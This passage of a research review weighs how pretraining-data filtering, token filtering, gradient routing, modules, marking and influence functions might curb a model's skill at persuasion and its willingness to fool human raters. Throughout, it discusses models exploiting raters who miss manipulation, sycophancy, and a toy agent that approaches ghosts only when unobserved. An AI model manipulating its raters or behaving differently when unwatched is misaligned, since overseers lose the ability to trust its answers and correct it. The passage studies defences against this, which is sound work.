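Recent surveys of the research differ on how far filtering can control dispositions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes evidence that filtering can keep complex scientific knowledge out of a model but cannot remove simpler tendencies such as toxicity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more optimistic, stating that work on pretraining data can build strong safeguards against both harmful abilities and harmful tendencies. However, that work includes adding and rewriting text as well as filtering, and the results for adding and rewriting are better.

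Bengio and colleagues say that filtering works better on "broad domains of knowledge" than on "narrower behaviours". This is compatible with the idea that concentrated knowledge is easier to filter than diffuse knowledge, because "broad" and "narrower" describe the size of a subject, while "concentrated" and "diffuse" describe how it is spread through a corpus. Biology related to weapons covers many facts, but they appear in relatively few documents. Examples of insulting someone, a narrow behaviour, appear almost everywhere.

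However, a small subject can be hard to filter. Casper and colleagues conclude from the experiments so far that filtering gives durable protection when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, but not a niche scientific topic. One possible reason is that a model can work out a missing topic from the rest of the field. If so, removing a few papers on persuasion while leaving the rest of psychology in the corpus might achieve little.

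### Three parts of persuasion

Persuasion involves knowledge, skill and willingness, which can change separately. Suppose a model knows from a published experiment that people trust a speaker more after the speaker admits a small mistake. Using this in an answer about tax takes skill, because the model has to choose a mistake that seems honest but does not make the rater doubt the rest of the answer. A model with that skill might still be unwilling to use it, and might answer honestly instead. Chang and colleagues' training, for example, may have made a model more willing to persuade people without making it more skilled at it.

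None of the experiments on dispositions involved persuading raters, so the table shows what their results would suggest if they carried over.

| Source | Facts about persuasion | Skill | Willingness to use it on raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | A filter could remove precise facts found in few documents | A filter would probably fail, because the skill comes from many documents | A filter would give little lasting protection |
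| Rathi and Radford | A filtered model could learn to refuse questions that use unfamiliar technical terms | Refusal would be harder to teach, because persuasion uses ordinary words | The same problem would apply, though they expect filtering to help with some dispositions |
| Li and colleagues | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | A filtered model might manipulate less at first but be harder to correct |
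| Maini and colleagues | Rewriting would keep the facts | Rewriting might keep much of the skill | Filtering alone might weaken later safety training, while explaining the harm would strengthen it |
| Tice and colleagues | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Filtering might help, but adding examples of honest assistants would help more |

The case for filtering is strongest for facts. Tice and colleagues still see value in filtering out detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, because these could help a model work out when someone is watching. Studies of how raters make mistakes are a similar target for filtering.

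The predictions about skill are the least certain. A model may need little skill to produce toxic text or comply with harmful requests, whereas the ability to persuade a careful rater varies greatly between models. The experiments on toxic text are therefore weak evidence about whether a filter would reduce that ability. Better but indirect evidence comes from the variety of text in which people influence one another, and from Ruis and colleagues' finding that models learn mathematical procedures from many examples.

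Willingness to manipulate also differs from toxicity in how training on ratings affects it. Raters can usually see an insult and mark the answer down, so training on their ratings tends to make a model more polite. But successful manipulation gets a higher rating because the rater does not notice it. Li and colleagues found that a trait was easier to reduce when a model had been pretrained on more examples of it, but the trait might also be easier to strengthen. A model pretrained on a lot of text about manipulation might then be easier for a developer to correct, but also quicker to learn manipulation from ratings that reward it. Neither Li and colleagues nor Tice and colleagues trained their models on ratings from people who could be fooled in this way.

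Adding text might still make a model less willing to exploit its raters. A developer could write stories in which an assistant notices that a rater is about to approve a wrong answer and points out the error. If these stories worked as well as Tice and colleagues' examples, the model would be less likely to use a trick when training on ratings began, even if it knew how the trick worked. Tice and colleagues did test for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), which is close to rater exploitation, but the results they highlight combine it with other kinds of misbehaviour.

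Such stories would have to describe how the rater could be fooled, so a persuasion filter might delete them. A developer trying to make a model less able to manipulate people would therefore remove some text that a developer trying to make it less willing might want to keep or even add.

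## Would filtering passages, or isolating knowledge inside the model, work better?

Filtering out individual words removes medical knowledge better than deleting whole documents does. Confining knowledge to a removable part of the network works better than filtering when many labels are missing. Nobody appears to have tried either method on persuasion. Word-by-word filtering would probably work poorly, because a story teaches persuasion more through its sequence of events than through particular words. Confinement looks somewhat more promising, but the developer would have to remove the ability to persuade without damaging the abilities it overlaps with.

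### Filtering word by word

When an article contains one unwanted paragraph, a document filter either deletes the whole article or keeps the paragraph with it. Keeping the paragraph can matter because models learn even from short fragments. Rathi and Radford point to GPT-2, which learned some French from stray phrases in English documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as a neighbouring subject to preserve.

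They first labelled single tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. One language model wrote descriptions of the features in an existing autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, and another picked out the medical ones. After the researchers dropped unreliable descriptions, 600 features remained. They labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of these. They then added neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, and repeated this until the labels stopped changing, so the labels could cover all of "insert the catheter" instead of only the last word.

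Running the autoencoder over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so the researchers trained a small, simple classifier instead. Whether "virus" is a medical word depends on the words around it, so they first trained small language models to read text in both directions. They then fitted the classifier to those models' internal activity, using 8.2 million labelled tokens. Its F1 on web pages was 0.894.

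The researchers tried two ways of using the flags. Loss masking does not train the model to predict a flagged token, but the model still reads it. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

### Results on medicine

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and measured how well they predicted medical papers. The largest model trained with token removal did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering. The token-removal figure probably depends on extrapolation, because even the smallest model would have used about one nine-hundredth as much computation as the largest. This estimate assumes that computation grows roughly with the square of a model's size, as it does in this kind of training.

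The contrast was smaller on medical exams, because both kinds of filtering left the models near chance on two sets of questions. The difference was clearer when the models wrote their own answers. For example, one model trained on filtered text described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

Token filtering also did less damage than document filtering to the models' knowledge of biology. Among models that were equally bad at predicting medical papers, those trained with token filtering predicted biology papers better. Biology exam scores still fell slightly, but scores in other subjects did not.

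They then trained the largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The model trained with document filtering refused other questions almost as often as health questions.

### What labelling errors do

These results depend on good labels. The classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on about 11 per cent of tokens, and Rathi and Radford added further errors by flipping its decisions at random. For a flip rate r, the total error rate is

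1 − 0.89(1 − r) − 0.11r

Flipping one decision in ten therefore raises the error rate from 11 to about 19 per cent. The first few added errors removed much of the filter's effect, and then the decline levelled off.

For comparison, the best film-dialogue classifier described earlier got about 23 per cent of dialogues wrong. The comparison is rough, because judging a dialogue is a different task from judging a word. The classifier's mistakes may also do more harm than random ones, because a classifier that consistently misses skilful flattery leaves the most instructive examples in the corpus.

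A developer with a poor classifier can lower the threshold and remove more text. Rathi and Radford found that large enough models could still learn the subjects they were meant to learn from what remained, though aggressive filtering made the models somewhat worse at everything. They also found that classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse at flagging tokens. Annotators looking for persuasion would therefore not have to label every word.

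### Which words teach flattery?

Suppose a novel contains this paragraph:

> Mr Pym had twice refused to lend his boat. On Sunday Clara admired its varnish and asked how he had managed it without a professional. He talked about sandpaper for an hour. As she was leaving, he asked whether she still needed the boat.

The paragraph teaches that a compliment can win over someone who has refused a direct request. No single word in it says so. A token filter might flag the compliment, the offer or both:

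| Flagged words | What the model can learn with loss masking | What it can learn with removal |
|---|---|---|
| The compliment | To expect the offer after reading the compliment, which is the whole lesson | That a man who refused later changed his mind |
| The offer | To write a compliment after a refusal | The same |
| Both | That a compliment gets Mr Pym talking | That Mr Pym refused and then talked about sandpaper |

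Only the filtering in the last cell removes the lesson, and it deletes half of the paragraph. The filter would have to do the same in every story where flattery works. In *Othello*, Desdemona drops the handkerchief in the third act and Othello kills her in the fifth, so a classifier that judged each line by its immediate surroundings might miss the connection. Casper and colleagues list a similar open question, whether unsafe abilities can emerge from text a filter has approved as harmless.

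Medical text is different because much of its content is in the technical words. A sentence about treatment is of little use without the drug's name and dose. The nearest equivalent in persuasion is explicit material, such as the names of cognitive biases or a list of sales tactics quoted in a news report. Token filtering could remove that material and keep the rest of the report, or remove a propagandist's comment below an article and keep the article.

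Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier looks for tokens related to medical knowledge, while the ideal filter would remove the tokens that improve medical ability. Text may improve the ability without mentioning the subject, or discuss the subject and teach little. In medicine the two overlapped enough for the filter to work. They may hardly overlap in the boat paragraph, which could improve persuasive ability even though most readers would say its subject is boats.

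### Confining knowledge to part of the network

A developer could instead keep the text and control where the model stores what it learns. After each batch of text, the training algorithm calculates how to change each weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) blocks some of those changes so that labelled text mainly alters a reserved part of the network. The developer deletes that part after training.

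The researchers tested routing on children's stories, trying to remove knowledge of stories that mentioned forests or trees. When they labelled only some of those stories, routing removed more of the knowledge than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at predicting other stories. They attribute the advantage to what they call absorption. Once the reserved part has learned to predict the labelled stories, it also helps to predict unlabelled ones, so training does less to teach the rest of the network the same thing. In another model they routed only the word "California", and the names of Oregon, Colorado and Sacramento also became closely associated with the reserved part.

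Absorption would be useful for persuasion, since no classifier is likely to find every example. But the evidence from larger models is mixed. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology words in a model with 700 million weights. Deleting the reserved part at first damaged the model's predictions more on ordinary web text than on biology papers. The damage was greater on biology papers, as expected, only after a little repair training and then retraining on two biology papers. At that point, prediction error was 0.18 above its original level on biology papers and 0.03 above it on web text.

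Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version and measured how much unlabelled text leaked into the rest of the network. They trained a model on stories in English and Spanish, then deleted the part reserved for Spanish. In one run, they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens:

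leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

With a filter, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. With isolation, leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. However, Spanish is unusually easy to isolate, since most of its words never appear in English stories.

In a harder test, the researchers tried to remove biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia. For the same general performance, their method left the model worse at biology than filtering did, but it needed 5 or 6 per cent more computation than ordinary training. They then retrained the models on biology articles. Their model and one trained with a strict filter both needed 92 million biology tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model, while a model treated with unlearning needed 13 million.

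*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that has a small, separate module for each restricted subject, which the developer can switch off. The researchers tested virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. With complete labels, switching off a module worked about as well as filtering, in models with up to 5 billion weights. They then withheld half the labels when training models with 800 million weights. The filtered model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model that had done 85 per cent of its training, compared with 60 per cent for the modular model with its modules switched off.

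Modules could reduce one drawback of a persuasion filter, because a company could switch persuasion on for a customer who wants a campaign speech and leave it off elsewhere. But nobody knows whether the separation would last through training on human ratings. Roland and colleagues say this training could strengthen or erode it. If the training rewards persuasive answers while the module is off, the remaining weights may learn to produce them.

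Cloud and colleagues also tried routing during reinforcement learning, in a toy version of the problem where a rater cannot check every answer. A program moved around a grid towards either a diamond, which the researchers wanted, or a ghost, which they did not. The researchers could only sometimes see which it had reached. With ordinary rewards, the program learned to avoid ghosts when they could see the result and to approach nearby ghosts when they could not. With routing, separate parts of the network learned the two behaviours, and the researchers used only the part that went to diamonds. With labels showing the result 5 per cent of the time, routing worked about as well as other methods did with six times as many labels.

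A developer might similarly label a few answers known to have fooled raters and route what the model learns from them into a removable part. This would act during the training in which the model learns to exploit raters, which no pretraining filter does. But a grid with two destinations is far simpler than the setting a chatbot works in, and Cloud and colleagues warn that a model may not behave coherently after such a part is removed.

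### Marking text or training against it

In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) leave hazardous knowledge in the model and try to control when the model uses it. They continued pretraining finished chat models on biology papers, with a special marker before each sentence that scored as hazardous. They then trained the models to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and to refuse when it was absent. The company that runs the model never supplies the marker to the public.

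In a 14-billion-weight model trained with markers, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell from 79.2 to 17.9 per cent, which is below chance because refusals count as wrong. General accuracy fell from 79.7 to 74.2 per cent. Ordinary refusal training cut the hazardous score further, to 1.9 per cent, but general accuracy fell to 47.9 per cent. It also made the model refuse 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions, compared with 33 for the model trained with markers. Training with markers protects only models that a company keeps on its own servers, because the knowledge remains in the weights.

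Marking would be hard to adapt to rater exploitation because the rater's question is usually innocent, as in the tax example, so there is nothing dangerous to refuse. A developer could train the model to answer misleadingly with the marker and honestly without it, but training on ratings would then reward misleading answers without the marker. Lee and colleagues did not test whether the separation survives such training.

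DETER, which Glarou and Jaggi tested on medicine, trains the model to get worse at predicting the most medical parts of the text that a filter has removed. In their main experiments, they filtered out 20 per cent of the corpus and took one training step of this kind after every 50 ordinary ones.

In the billion-weight model, undoing the protection took 2.09 million tokens of medical papers, compared with 0.10 million for filtering alone. That is a 20-fold advantage, but at 100,000 tokens per book, it means only about 21 books instead of one, and an attacker could easily find 21 books. The advantage did grow with model size, from threefold at 113 million weights.

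Glarou and Jaggi also tested token filtering. Undoing it took 230,000 tokens of retraining, about twice as many as undoing document filtering. Rathi and Radford had found that it took nearly nine times as many in a model with 1.8 billion weights. The two experiments differed in model size and in how much text they removed, so it is unclear how much protection token filtering adds against retraining.

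Classifier mistakes could do more damage with DETER than with a filter. If a filter wrongly flags an honest charity appeal, the model doesn't train on it. DETER might also train the model to be worse at predicting similar text. Glarou and Jaggi did not systematically test the effect of classifier errors. Biology suffered some extra damage in their experiments, and honest appeals are probably closer to manipulative ones than biology is to medicine.

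### Choosing text by its measured influence

A developer can use influence functions to filter training data without deciding what each text is about. The developer measures how much each example contributes to an unwanted behaviour and removes the largest contributors. Ruis and colleagues used influence functions to trace answers about facts and reasoning back to training data.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested this on fine-tuning data. Training a model on bad advice in one area can make it behave badly in others, and their model gave harmful answers about 45 per cent of the time after training on bad career advice. They estimated the influence of each example, removed a fifth of the examples and trained the model again:

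| Examples removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random fifth | about 45% |
| The most influential fifth | about 40% |
| The least influential fifth | almost 55% |

Removing the examples that a standard harmfulness classifier rated worst made no significant difference. The influence scores therefore captured something the classifier missed, but removing a fifth of the data still left most of the bad behaviour. Training on a random 5 per cent of the examples produced about as many harmful answers as training on the full set. If persuasion know-how is similarly easy to learn from a small sample, deleting the most influential texts would achieve little.

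As in Ruis and colleagues' study, the ranking depended on the model. Scores from two different models were sometimes negatively correlated, while scores from repeated runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Paulo and colleagues could not explain why some examples mattered more, though the influential ones were somewhat more likely to be overconfident and clearly wrong.

The computation required is another obstacle. Their dataset had 5,900 training examples, while a pretraining corpus has hundreds of millions of documents. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that approximations gave comparable results with about a tenth of the computation, but again on data used after pretraining. Rathi and Radford suggest filtering pretraining data by influence as a direction for future work.

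To apply this to persuasion, a developer would first need a way to measure the behaviour. One candidate is the scoring model that Hackenburg and colleagues trained to predict changes of opinion. For rater exploitation, a better measure would be how often raters approve answers known to be wrong, as in Wen and colleagues' experiments. People would have to judge many answers before the calculation could begin.

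### What each method would need

| Method | What the developer would have to label | When a test of persuasion is needed | What has to be separable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token filtering | Nearly all the phrases that teach persuasion | To check the result | The lesson has to lie in particular words |
| Routing or modules | A representative share of the passages | To check the result | The skill has to be removable without damaging explanation or understanding of people |
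| Marking | Manipulative passages, and pairs of misleading and honest answers | To check the result | The model has to keep the two kinds of answer apart when ratings reward the misleading kind |
| Filtering plus training against the text | Clearly manipulative passages, with few mistakes | To check the result | Honest appeals have to be different enough to survive |
| Selection by influence | No topics, but many scored answers | Before selection can begin | The most influential texts must not also teach much that is useful |

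Better labels would not solve the separation problem. Cloud and colleagues call abilities entangled when they depend on the same things. Their example is that general biology includes much of what someone needs to make a biological weapon. They argue that routing may allow a better compromise than filtering in such cases, but Roland and colleagues warn that a clean separation may be impossible with any method.

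Persuasive skill may be harder to separate from a model's other abilities than biology knowledge is. Much of the persuasive power that Hackenburg and colleagues measured came from supplying relevant facts, an ability no developer would want to delete. A model also needs to know what Mr Pym is proud of, whether it is flattering him or choosing him a birthday present. To find out how much of the skill is separable, developers could route what the model learns from persuasive passages into a module, switch that module off, and test whether the model has become worse at consoling a friend or explaining a tax rule.
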